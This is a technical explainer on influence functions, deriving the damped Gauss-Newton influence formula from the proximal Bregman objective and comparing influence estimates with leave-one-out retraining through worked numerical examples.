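# Influence functions as approximations to the proximal Bregman response function

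## Influence functions and the problem of testing them on neural networks

An influence function is a first-order estimate of how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or slightly less. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s to find observations with an unusually large effect on a fitted model, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into mainstream machine learning. Researchers use it to trace a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it, to find wrongly labeled examples, and to identify training images that an attacker could benefit from altering. Influence functions are attractive because they need only calculations on the trained model, whereas measuring the effect of removing each example directly means retraining the model once per example.

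For deep neural networks, influence function estimates often disagree with the results of retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because influence functions approximate a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Readers need the classical formula and the conditions behind it to follow this explanation.

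### The classical formula

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, written together as a vector θ. For a training example z, the loss L(z, θ) measures how far the network's output lies from the desired one. Training searches for parameters that make the average training loss small:

R(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ),

where N is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter moves. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R, so it records how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. A large positive eigenvalue corresponds to a steep-walled valley and a zero eigenvalue to a flat floor, while a negative one means that the loss curves downward, as it does across a ridge.

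Now give one example z an extra weight ε and minimize

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε = +1/N adds a second copy of z to the training set, and setting ε = −1/N removes z by cancelling its share of the average. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) follows this convention. The 2022 paper uses the opposite sign, so a positive ε there removes an example and the minus sign in the formula below disappears. The response function θ⋆(ε) gives the minimizing parameters for each ε, and θ⋆(0) is the ordinary trained model θ⋆.

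Influence functions replace the curve θ⋆(ε) by its tangent at ε = 0. The derivation is short. At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so for every small ε

∇R(θ⋆(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ⋆(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term contributes H times the unknown derivative of θ⋆, the second contributes ∇L(z, θ⋆), and solving for the unknown gives

dθ⋆/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ⋆) at ε = 0.

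Multiplying by ε gives the predicted shift in the parameters. The gradient gives the direction in which z alone would move them. The inverse Hessian increases this movement along flat directions and reduces it along steep ones, where moving would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points.

The tangent can be a close approximation in a one-parameter case, such as estimating an average. Let θ be the estimate, with loss ½(θ − x)² on each observation x. The Hessian is 1, so the formula gives a change of −(x − θ⋆)/N when x is removed. The exact change has N − 1 in place of N. If 100 observations average 10, removing one whose value is 30 shifts the mean by −0.202, and the formula gives −0.200.

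Shifts in millions of weights mean little to anyone, so in practice people ask about a query: a test example, or some output of the model, whose change they want to attribute. By the chain rule, the predicted change in the loss on a query q is

−ε ∇L(q, θ⋆)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ⋆).

Without the factor ε, this expression is the influence score of z on q. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a positive score means that more weight on z raises the loss on the query, so z harms that prediction, while a negative score means that z helps. The step that takes the most computation is multiplying H⁻¹ by a gradient (the inverse-Hessian-vector product), because H has one row and one column per parameter. Each query needs only one such product, after which scoring each training example takes only its gradient and a dot product.

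### What the formula assumes, and what deep networks do to the assumptions

The derivation requires that the training loss R has a unique minimum, that training reaches it, and that the Hessian is invertible there. Koh and Liang met these conditions by assuming that R is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, satisfies this assumption with a penalty on large weights.

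*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the formula also works without convexity, at a strict local minimum of a loss with many minima, where it predicts how that minimum moves. A new training run may end in a different minimum, so the formula may not predict the result of retraining.

Each assumption usually fails in a deep network. Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the one that training finds depends on the initial weights and the course of training. This means there is no single response function to take the tangent of. Training also tends to stop early, because running to convergence takes too much compute or makes the model overfit. The gradient of the average loss is therefore not zero at the final parameters θˢ, and the first line of the derivation is false.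 The small convolutional network (an image classifier) in Koh and Liang's own experiments had not converged after 500,000 iterations. Another 500,000, each using the full training set, lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

The curvature of the loss causes another problem. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) summarizes measurements of trained deep networks, which consistently find a few large Hessian eigenvalues and many close to zero. Inverting H means dividing by these eigenvalues. A gradient component of 0.01 along a direction of curvature 0.000001 becomes a predicted shift of 10,000 per unit of ε, or a full unit for the removal of one example in 10,000. At that distance, a tangent drawn at θˢ may approximate the real loss poorly. If any eigenvalue is exactly zero, H has no inverse. Dividing by a negative eigenvalue reverses the direction of the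 step, so the formula can predict that giving an example more weight will make the model worse on that same example.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Practitioners responded by damping the Hessian H, adding a positive number λ to each diagonal entry to get H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. This raises every eigenvalue by λ, which barely changes the curvature in steep directions but gives nearly flat ones a curvature of about λ, so they can no longer produce enormous shifts. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 on their unconverged network, whose Hessian was not positive definite. Damping alone makes an indefinite Hessian positive definite only if λ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, and a λ that large may outweigh much of the genuine curvature.

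Hence the second change, which replaces the Hessian by the Gauss-Newton matrix G. A network's loss comes about in two stages: the parameters determine the outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. For training example i, let Jᵢ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and let Sᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

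G = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Sᵢ Jᵢ.

This is the Hessian one would get if the outputs were a linear function of the parameters near θˢ. It omits what *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) calls the "residual-weighted curvature of the model output", which is the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, multiplied by the errors the model still makes. The omitted part is zero for a linear model or when the network fits its training data perfectly.

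The gain is that G cannot have negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, which holds for the two most common losses, squared error and cross-entropy. For any direction v, the curvature vᵀGv is an average of terms (Jᵢv)ᵀSᵢ(Jᵢv), and convexity makes each of them zero or positive. With damping, every eigenvalue of G + λI is at least λ, so the inverse always exists. The working formula for neural networks is then

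−(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ),

with the gradient taken at the parameters where training happened to stop. It remains a standard choice: both *Steering by Influence* (2026) and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) adopt it. But the classical derivation no longer stands behind it. Somebody who computes this expression at θˢ gets a well-defined vector, and whether that vector predicts the effect of removing an example becomes a matter for experiment.

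### Comparing the estimates with retraining

The obvious way to test influence functions is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example, training again, and comparing the new model with the original. Retraining can repeat the whole run from the original initialization (a cold start) or continue from the final parameters θˢ (a warm start). A warm start takes far less compute, and both give the same model if the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it. *Under the Influence* (2026) defines the target of influence functions by retraining from scratch, though much of the early evidence came from warm starts.

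Koh and Liang's results were encouraging. For logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for the 500 training images with the largest predicted effect on one misclassified test image. On the convolutional network, the Pearson correlation was 0.86. (A value of 1 means that predicted and actual changes lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) However, this second test was fairly easy, because the network had only 2,616 parameters, the retraining ran for 30,000 steps from a warm start, and the comparison covered only the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence.

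Harder tests gave worse and less consistent results. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, also retrained from the final parameters, on networks of increasing size. In a tiny network on the Iris flower data, where they could compute the exact Hessian, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 if training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.508 if it did not. Without the penalty, the Hessian was singular and needed damping, as the theory would suggest. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the Pearson correlation fell from 0.95 in a small convolutional network to 0.24 in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, both with weight decay. Depth and weight decay do not explain all the results, since on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, the correlation for the 13-layer network VGG13 was 0.67 with weight decay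 and 0.79 without. Agreement also dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues repeated the small-network test on training examples of modest predicted influence.

Some of the poor results came from the leave-one-out retraining used to test influence functions. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between the estimated and retrained effects for two test images. They then trained the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data), the same length as their leave-one-out runs, with nothing removed. The loss on one of those test images fell by 0.679. A change that large from extra training alone can easily mask the effect of removing a single image.

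Bae and colleagues ran both kinds of retraining under tighter control. They trained a base network for K epochs and then deleted 20 randomly chosen examples, one per run. The warm start added K/2 epochs from the final parameters. The cold start ran for one and a half times K epochs from the original initialization, and for the first K it kept the batch order of the base run, to limit differences due to chance. They also computed the PBRF, which is the change that reweighting an example produces when penalties hold the network's weights, and its predictions on the training data, close to where they are. The paper opens with three comparisons of predicted changes in test loss, one for logistic regression and two for a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers:

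| Model | Influence estimates compared with | Pearson | Spearman (ranks only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Leave-one-out retraining | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Leave-one-out retraining | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| Multilayer perceptron | PBRF | 0.974 | 0.916 |

The estimates are nearly perfect for logistic regression, where the assumptions hold, which rules out a simple error in the method. For the perceptron, they barely correlate with the results of retraining but track the PBRF closely. With only 20 deletions, two unrelated quantities can easily show a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44, so the 0.032 correlation with retraining is compatible with a weak real relation, but chance doesn't explain the 0.974 correlation with the PBRF.

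Using the Gauss-Newton matrix G instead of the Hessian does not explain the poor match with retraining either. When Bae and colleagues repeated the comparison for perceptrons on four datasets, the Pearson correlation with cold-start retraining ranged from −0.11 to 0.16 with G and from −0.19 to −0.01 with the Hessian.

Basu and colleagues concluded from their experiments that influence estimates in deep learning are fragile and often erroneous. Bae and colleagues replied that the estimates accurately approximate a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

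## The proximal Bregman objective, term by term

The PBRF is the solution of an optimization problem. Take a trained network with final parameters θˢ, choose an example z to reweight, and look for the parameters that minimize

Q(θ, ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here f(θ, xᵢ) stands for the network's outputs on the training input xᵢ. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs on that input lie from the old ones, and ‖θ − θˢ‖² is the squared distance between the new weights and the old. Grosse and colleagues call Q the proximal Bregman objective. The PBRF is its minimizer as a function of ε:

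θˢ(ε) = argmin Q(θ, ε),

where "argmin" means the θ at which Q is smallest. The classical response function minimizes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), so the two problems share the reweighted loss of z. The difference is that the average training loss R has gone and two penalties on change have taken its place.

Penalties of this kind come from the study of optimizers. *Chapter 3* of Grosse's course notes on neural network training (2021) describes proximal methods, which at each step minimize a function plus a penalty on the distance from the previous step. The distance can be measured between weights or between outputs. *Amortized Proximal Optimization* (Bae, Vicol and colleagues, 2022) argued that many of the most effective optimizers for neural networks trade off both distances against the loss. In an optimizer, the function is the loss on the current batch, and the center of the penalties moves with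 every step. The PBRF uses a single example instead of a batch, and its penalties stay centered on θˢ.

### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

Write ℓ(y, t) for the loss as a function of the outputs y and the target t, so that L(zᵢ, θ) = ℓ(f(θ, xᵢ), tᵢ), and write yˢ for the outputs at θˢ. The Bregman divergence for example i is

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y, tᵢ) − ℓ(yˢ, tᵢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ, tᵢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ),

with the gradient taken in the outputs, not in the weights. The part after the first minus sign is the tangent to the loss at the old outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the divergence as the amount by which the loss at y exceeds this tangent. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed.

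For squared error, ℓ(y, t) = ½‖y − t‖², the gradient at the old outputs is yˢ − t. Substituting it gives

D(y, yˢ) = ½‖y − t‖² − ½‖yˢ − t‖² − (yˢ − t)ᵀ(y − yˢ) = ½‖y − yˢ‖².

For squared-error loss, the Bregman divergence between the old and new outputs does not depend on the target. Suppose the target is 3, the old output is 2 and the new output is 2.5. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, which would be an improvement in ordinary training. The tangent to the loss at the old output has slope −1 and reaches 0 at the new output, so the divergence is 0.125, half the square of the change. Moving away from the target, to 1.5, would give the same divergence.

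Classification works the same way with a little more algebra. The outputs are now logits, one number per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities pₖ = exp(yₖ)/Z(y), where Z(y) is the sum of exp(yⱼ) over all classes. The target t is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, then becomes

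ℓ(y, t) = log Z(y) − tᵀy,

and its gradient is p − t. In the divergence, the target appears once in the change of the loss and once in the tangent, with opposite signs:

D(y, yˢ) = log Z(y) − log Z(yˢ) − tᵀ(y − yˢ) − (pˢ − t)ᵀ(y − yˢ)
= log Z(y) − log Z(yˢ) − (pˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the old predictions to the new ones, Σₖ pˢₖ log(pˢₖ/pₖ). Grosse derives this form for a whole family of distributions. It is the expected loss in log probability from using the new predictions when the old ones are correct.

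The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With two classes, if the old model gives one class a probability of 0.8 and the new model gives it 0.99, the divergence is about 0.43. If the probability changes from 0.99 to 0.8 instead, the divergence is only about 0.18. The first divergence is larger because the new model nearly rules out an outcome to which the old model gave a probability of 0.2.

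The labels drop out of the Bregman divergence in both cases because the target enters each loss only through a constant and a term linear in the outputs, and these cancel when the tangent is subtracted. For a classifier, this holds when the outputs are the logits, which is the usual choice. If the outputs were the probabilities, the loss would be −log p for the correct class, and the divergence would depend on which class is correct.

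### The model's own predictions as soft targets

Bae and colleagues point out that, for squared error and cross-entropy, the first term is equivalent to the training loss on a new dataset with the same inputs but with the predictions of θˢ as targets. For squared error, ½‖y − yˢ‖² is already the loss with yˢ as the target. For cross-entropy, the loss with pˢ as the target equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of pˢ, which does not depend on θ and so does not affect where the minimum lies.

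Such targets are "soft" because they spread probability over several classes. If the trained model gives a photograph labelled "cat" a probability of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog, ordinary training keeps pushing the cat probability towards 1, whereas the first term of Q pulls it towards its current value of 0.8. Distillation also uses soft targets, to train a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Here the teacher is the trained model, and the student starts as an identical copy.

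Suppose we upweight the cat photograph z, which is already in the training set, by ε = +1/N. The first term contains the old prediction as a target for z, with weight 1/N, and the middle term adds the true label with the same weight. Together they act like one target halfway between the two, a probability of 0.9 for cat. The output for z would move to 0.9 if nothing else constrained it, but in a network with shared weights, the weight penalty and the other N − 1 examples usually keep it from moving that far.

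### Starting from a model that has not converged

At ε = 0 the middle term vanishes, leaving two penalties that are never negative and are both zero at θˢ. The weight penalty is positive everywhere else, so the final parameters θˢ are the unique global minimum of Q. As Barez and colleagues point out, this holds whether or not training converged.

The gradients at θˢ show what the replacement removes. For the ordinary reweighted objective and for Q, they are

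∇R(θˢ) + ε ∇L(z, θˢ) and ε ∇L(z, θˢ).

The first of these contains ∇R(θˢ), the gradient remaining when training stopped. An optimizer that continues from θˢ will follow this gradient downhill even at ε = 0, when no example is added or removed. Q lacks this gradient because each Bregman divergence subtracts the tangent of its loss, so any movement away from θˢ is a response to z.

The average from the previous section, with 100 observations whose mean is 10 and one of which is 30, makes a good test. Suppose that training stopped early, at θˢ = 8. Removing the observation and training to convergence gives 9.798, so the estimate rises by 1.798. Anyone who read this as the effect of the removal would conclude that the observation of 30 had been holding the average down. In fact, finishing the training contributes +2 and the removal contributes −0.202. The proximal Bregman objective for the same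 removal is

½(θ − 8)² − (1/100) · ½(θ − 30)² + (λ/2)(θ − 8)².

With λ = 0.001 its minimum lies at about 7.778, a change of −0.222, which now has the right sign. It differs slightly from −0.202 because the observation is 22 away from the unfinished estimate but only 20 from the finished one.

Bae and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a partly trained classifier that separates two classes of points in a plane. When they remove one point, warm-start retraining shifts the decision boundary across the whole plane because the network keeps fitting the other points. The influence estimate changes the boundary only around the removed point. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance and argue that influence functions, which exclude it, are more useful than retraining in this respect. That is reasonable for isolating the contribution of one example, but forecasting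 the result of further training also requires the part that Q leaves out.

### What each term prevents

Without the middle term, the model would stay at θˢ. Deleting each of the two penalties in turn makes its effect easier to see.

Delete the output penalty first. What remains is ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖², and setting its gradient to zero gives

θ − θˢ = −(ε/λ) ∇L(z, θ).

For small ε, this is an ordinary gradient step on z alone, with step size ε/λ. In a training set of 10,000 examples with λ = 0.001, adding a copy of z is a step of size 0.1. The calculation doesn't use the other 9,999 examples. Bae, Vicol and colleagues show the consequence in a regression problem with one input variable. When the update fits a single new example with only the weight penalty in place, the whole fitted curve shifts and overwrites the predictions everywhere else.

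The output penalty blocks this because it grows with how much a weight change alters the model's outputs on the training data. Moving the weights in a direction that barely changes those outputs therefore adds little penalty. *Steering by Influence*, a paper on controlling the outputs of language models, relies on this property, using influence scores to select examples that strengthen a given concept while requiring relatively little change to the model's existing behavior.

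With the output penalty restored and the weight penalty deleted, the curve in the same regression problem stays where it was except for a narrow spike at the new example. The fit improves at that one input and hardly at all at its neighbors, which is close to memorization. The output penalty cannot prevent this because, in the PBRF, it compares predictions only at the training inputs and does not constrain the network between them. Without a weight penalty, the response would also not be unique, even at ε = 0, because all weight settings that produce the same training outputs would tie. With both penalties, Bae, Vicol and colleagues obtain a local adjustment that also improves predictions on nearby examples.

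According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the weight penalty also keeps a step within the region where second-order approximations are accurate. This matters because the influence formula is such an approximation to Q.

When ε = +1/N, comparing Q at θˢ with Q at its minimum bounds how far the model can move. Q equals L(z, θˢ)/N at θˢ and cannot be larger at the minimum. If the loss is never negative, each of the three terms at the minimum is therefore at most L(z, θˢ)/N. For example, if the loss on z at θˢ is 1, the divergences over the training set sum to at most 1. With N = 10,000 and λ = 0.001, the weights can then move a distance of at most about 0.45. The PBRF therefore describes a small correction to a trained model, whatever part z may have played earlier in training.

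The response depends on the choice of λ in the weight penalty, and the objective does not determine which value is right. Distance in weight space also depends on which weights are used to represent a given function. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, doubling the weights and bias feeding into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it does not change the function the network computes. But the same change in behavior may then require a longer or shorter move. The output penalty avoids this problem because it depends only on the network's predictions.

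### Convexity and the complete removal of an example

The argument that θˢ is the minimum at ε = 0 requires a loss that is convex in the outputs. Where a loss curves downward, it falls below its tangent, and the "divergence" becomes negative. Moving away from the model's own predictions could then lower Q even with no example reweighted. The two standard losses are convex in the outputs. Because the requirement covers only how the loss depends on the outputs, the mapping from weights to outputs can be arbitrarily complicated.

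A less obvious difficulty arises when ε = −1/N, the value that stands for removing z. The example still has its own divergence in the first term, with weight 1/N, and the middle term now subtracts its loss with the same weight. Let y be the current outputs on z, and let g = ∇ℓ(yˢ, t) be the gradient at the old ones. Everything in Q that depends directly on y is then

(1/N)[ℓ(y, t) − ℓ(yˢ, t) − gᵀ(y − yˢ)] − (1/N) ℓ(y, t)
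= −(1/N) gᵀy + constant.

The convex function ℓ(y, t) has cancelled, leaving an expression that is linear in the outputs. It pushes y with constant strength in the direction g, which raises the loss on z. For the cat photograph, g is −0.2 for the cat logit and +0.2 for the dog logit, so Q keeps falling as the cat logit decreases and the dog logit increases. With cross-entropy, the example's own terms can lose their minimum even before full removal. This happens once the size of ε exceeds pˢ/N, where pˢ is the old probability of the correct class, so examples that the model fits badly reach this point soonest.

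To remove an example z, Q pushes the model away from z, whereas ordinary retraining without z merely ignores it. At a converged θˢ, the two objectives nevertheless have the same gradient. The gradients of the training losses sum to zero there, so dropping z from ordinary training leaves the negative of its gradient. In Q, the other examples contribute no gradient at θˢ because their targets are the current predictions, so that same gradient has to come from a term that directly increases the loss on z.

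Only the weight penalty and the divergences of the other N − 1 examples can stop that push. In a linear model they always do, and Q has exactly one minimum. The outputs are linear in θ, so the push is linear too, and a quadratic penalty eventually outgrows any linear term.

For a deep network, Q may have no global minimum. Suppose a chain of ReLU units runs through three layers of weights, is active on z but on no other training input, and moves the output on z in the direction g. If we multiply the weights along the chain and the bias of its first unit by c, the chain's contribution to the output grows like c³, while the weight penalty grows only like c². The predictions on the other training inputs don't change, so neither do their divergences. Q therefore falls without limit as c increases.

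For complete removal from a deep network, "argmin" therefore has to mean a local minimum. At ε = 0, Q curves upward from θˢ in every direction, with curvature of at least λ, so a slight change in ε shifts the minimum slightly without destroying it. *Groups Don't Move as One* states the result precisely. If the outputs and the loss are smooth enough around θˢ, a continuous path of strict local minima passes through θˢ at ε = 0. The PBRF is the point on this path at the chosen ε. An optimizer that starts from θˢ and takes modest steps will normally search for it in the right region.

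The theorem guarantees the path only for sufficiently small ε, and it does not determine whether −1/N is small enough for a given network. A large training set helps because it makes 1/N small. Removing a group of examples makes the condition harder to meet, because the cancellation affects every member of the group and leaves fewer divergences to keep the model's outputs close to those at θˢ. None of this affects the damped influence formula, which calculates the direction in which the path leaves θˢ at ε = 0.

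## How the objective leads to the damped influence formula

The damped influence formula follows from the proximal Bregman objective by the same steps as in the classical derivation, but with a different curvature matrix.

### From the objective to its derivative

At a minimum, the gradient of Q with respect to the parameters is zero. The divergences depend on θ only through the network's outputs, so the chain rule gives

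∇Q(θ, ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢ(θ)ᵀ eᵢ(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) + λ(θ − θˢ),

where Jᵢ(θ) is the Jacobian of the outputs on example i, now taken at θ, and

eᵢ(θ) = ∇ℓ(f(θ, xᵢ), tᵢ) − ∇ℓ(f(θˢ, xᵢ), tᵢ)

is the change in the output gradient of the loss since training stopped. For squared error this is the change in the prediction. For cross-entropy it is the change in the predicted probabilities, p − pˢ. At θ = θˢ and ε = 0 all three terms vanish, so one solution of ∇Q = 0 is already known.

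The implicit function theorem gives the conditions under which a known solution extends to a curve of solutions. The gradient ∇Q must be continuously differentiable around the known point, and its matrix of derivatives with respect to θ, the Hessian ∇²Q, must be invertible there. Then exactly one smooth curve θˢ(ε) passes through θˢ and satisfies ∇Q(θˢ(ε), ε) = 0 for every small ε.

Differentiating this equation along the curve gives

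∇²Q(θˢ(ε), ε) · dθˢ/dε + ∇L(z, θˢ(ε)) = 0.

The first term comes from the movement of the parameters. The second comes from ε itself, which appears in the gradient only as the multiplier of ∇L(z, θ). Setting ε to zero and solving for the unknown derivative gives

dθˢ/dε = −[∇²Q(θˢ, 0)]⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

### The second derivative is exactly G + λI

Each of the three terms of Q contributes to ∇²Q. The weight penalty contributes λI. The reweighted loss contributes ε ∇²L(z, θ), which is zero at ε = 0 however sharply the loss on z curves. For the divergences, the product rule gives

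∇²Dᵢ = Jᵢᵀ Sᵢ Jᵢ + Σₖ eᵢₖ ∇²fₖ(θ, xᵢ),

with k running over the network's outputs. The second part contains the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters, which is what makes a deep network hard to analyze. But it is multiplied by eᵢ, and at θˢ every eᵢ is zero because the predictions have not moved. Only the first part is left, and its average over the training set is G. Hence

dθˢ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ) at ε = 0.

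Because G has no negative eigenvalues and λ is positive, the inverse exists, as the theorem requires.

The Hessian of the training loss at the same point has the same structure but different multipliers:

H = G + (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ ∇²fₖ(θˢ, xᵢ), with rᵢ = ∇ℓ(f(θˢ, xᵢ), tᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the model's remaining error on example i. Using G in place of H discards the second part, but in the PBRF that part is already zero.

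A network with a single weight θ, shared by two layers, shows the difference. The input 1 produces the output θ². All 100 training examples have the input 1 and the target 4, the loss is squared error, and training stopped at θˢ = 1, well short of the solution θ = 2. The average training loss is ½(θ² − 4)², and its second derivative, 6θ² − 8, equals −2 at θˢ. The Jacobian, 2θ, equals 2 there, so G = 4. G omits the remaining −6, which is the error, −3, times the second derivative of the output, 2. The average divergence is ½(θ² − 1)², and its second derivative, 6θ² − 2, equals 4 at θˢ, the same as G.

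The curvature of the divergence equals the square of the Jacobian only at θˢ. At θ = 1.1 the curvature is 5.26 and the square of the Jacobian is 4.84, because the prediction has moved from its value at θˢ and the curvature of the output now also contributes to the divergence's curvature.

Grosse and colleagues stated the formula for general networks in 2023, citing the implicit function theorem. The appendix of *Groups Don't Move as One* works through the product rule and adds that, for networks with kinks, such as those built from ReLU units, the argument applies only where the required derivatives exist in a neighborhood of θˢ.

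### The linearized objective

The 2022 paper reached the formula differently. In their appendix, Bae and colleagues differentiate the PBRF only for linear models, and obtain the inverse of H + λI, with the full Hessian taken at θˢ. For a linear model, H and G coincide. For neural networks they simplified the objective first, with three replacements:

- The outputs become linear in the parameters: f(θˢ, xᵢ) + Jᵢ(θ − θˢ).
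- The loss inside each divergence becomes its second-order expansion around the old outputs.
- The reweighted loss on z becomes its tangent at θˢ.

Write y for the new outputs on example i and yˢ for the old. The expansion of the loss is

ℓ(yˢ, tᵢ) + rᵢᵀ(y − yˢ) + ½(y − yˢ)ᵀ Sᵢ (y − yˢ).

The divergence subtracts the first two terms, and the linear outputs turn y − yˢ into Jᵢ(θ − θˢ). With δ = θ − θˢ for the shift in the parameters, the simplified objective is, up to a constant,

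½ δᵀ(G + λI)δ + ε ∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀδ.

Its gradient is (G + λI)δ + ε ∇L(z, θˢ), and setting this to zero gives δ = −ε(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

The expansion in the 2022 paper omits the factor ½. That error alone would double the curvature of every divergence and put 2G into the formula. But the appendix also omits a factor of 2 when differentiating the result, so the two errors cancel and the published formula is correct.

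The simplified objective is convex and has exactly one minimum for every value of ε. The formula therefore returns an answer even when removing an example leaves Q itself with no minimum, and the answer gives no indication that this has happened.

*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also derives the formula from the linearized objective. This derivation is sound, but it can obscure the fact that implicit differentiation gives the PBRF's starting direction, including G, without linearizing the network. The approximation comes from following that direction for a finite distance.

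### Exact derivative, approximate value

Under the smoothness conditions, −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ) is exactly the derivative of the PBRF at ε = 0. Multiplying this derivative by ε gives a first-order approximation to the change in the parameters at ε = +1/N or −1/N.

Barez and colleagues make the first claim. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, make the second, that the linear estimate approximately equals the minimizer of the proximal Bregman objective. *Steering by Influence* calls the damped formula "the exact influence" for the PBRF. This is correct if "influence" means the derivative at zero, but a reader could easily take it to mean the exact effect of adding an example.

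The single-weight network shows how the two claims come apart. Let λ = 1, which is far larger than usual but keeps the numbers round. The gradient of the loss on any one example at θˢ is −6, so the derivative is 6/(4 + 1) = 1.2. Minimizing Q numerically gives the true response:

| Change to the training set | ε | Shift by the formula | Shift of the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one copy | +0.01 | +0.0120 | +0.0119 |
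| Remove one example | −0.01 | −0.0120 | −0.0121 |
| Add ten copies | +0.10 | +0.120 | +0.108 |
| Remove ten examples | −0.10 | −0.120 | −0.133 |

The formula is off by about 1% for one example and about 10% for ten. The absolute error grows roughly a hundredfold when ε grows tenfold, as expected of an estimate that omits terms in ε². The formula also gives equal and opposite shifts for adding and removing examples, whereas the PBRF shifts more for removing them than for adding them.

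Part of the error comes from the divergences, whose curvature changes when the predictions move, and part comes from the formula's linear approximation of the loss on z. The group estimator in *Groups Don't Move as One* corrects some of the second part by adding ε times the Gauss-Newton curvature of the reweighted examples to the linearized objective. In the single-weight network, this changes the denominator from 5 to 5.4 when ten copies are added and to 4.6 when ten examples are removed. The estimated shifts become 0.111 and −0.130, both closer to the PBRF.

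Predicting the effect on a query adds one more approximation, because the query loss is also nonlinear between the old and new parameters. In most of the trained networks that Bae and colleagues measured, the linearization error was far smaller than the gap between the PBRF and retraining.

### Reading the formula one direction at a time

The matrix G is symmetric, so its eigenvectors form a set of perpendicular directions in weight space, each with its own curvature σⱼ ≥ 0, which damping raises to σⱼ + λ. If gⱼ is the component of ∇L(z, θˢ) along direction j, the predicted shift along that direction is

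−ε gⱼ / (σⱼ + λ).

The two numbers in the denominator, σⱼ and λ, come from the two penalties in the proximal Bregman objective. Moving a short distance s along direction j adds about ½σⱼs² to the average output divergence and exactly ½λs² to the weight penalty, and changes the reweighted loss by about ε gⱼ s. The predicted shift is the value of s that minimizes the sum of these three terms.

The table shows how far a gradient component of 0.01 moves the parameters per unit of ε, without damping and with λ = 0.001:

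| Curvature σ | Without damping | With λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 9.99 |

The last row is the earlier case in which removing one of 10,000 examples moved the weights by a full unit. With damping, they move by 0.001. Where σ is much larger than λ, the output penalty determines the shift, and λ has little effect on it. Where σ is much smaller than λ, the shift is close to gⱼ/λ in size, so doubling λ roughly halves it.

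Exactly flat directions cause less trouble than nearly flat ones, at least when z is a training example. With squared error or cross-entropy, σⱼ can be zero only if a small step along direction j changes no training prediction to first order. The loss on z then does not change to first order either, so gⱼ is zero and the predicted shift is zero for any λ. If z is outside the training set, its prediction may change along such a direction, and then only the weight penalty limits the shift.

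For a query with gradient components qⱼ, the influence score is

−Σⱼ qⱼ gⱼ / (σⱼ + λ).

Agreement between the two gradients therefore counts for more in flat directions than in steep ones, and λ determines how much more. Suppose the query gradient has a component of 1 along a steep direction with σ = 10 and another of 1 along a flat direction with σ = 0.001. The gradient of training example A has only a component of 3 along the steep direction, and that of example B has only a component of 1 along the flat one. With λ = 0.001, the scores are −0.3 for A and −500 for B, so B appears far more helpful to the query. Above about λ = 5, A appears more helpful, and with λ = 1,000 the scores are −0.00297 for A and −0.00100 for B.

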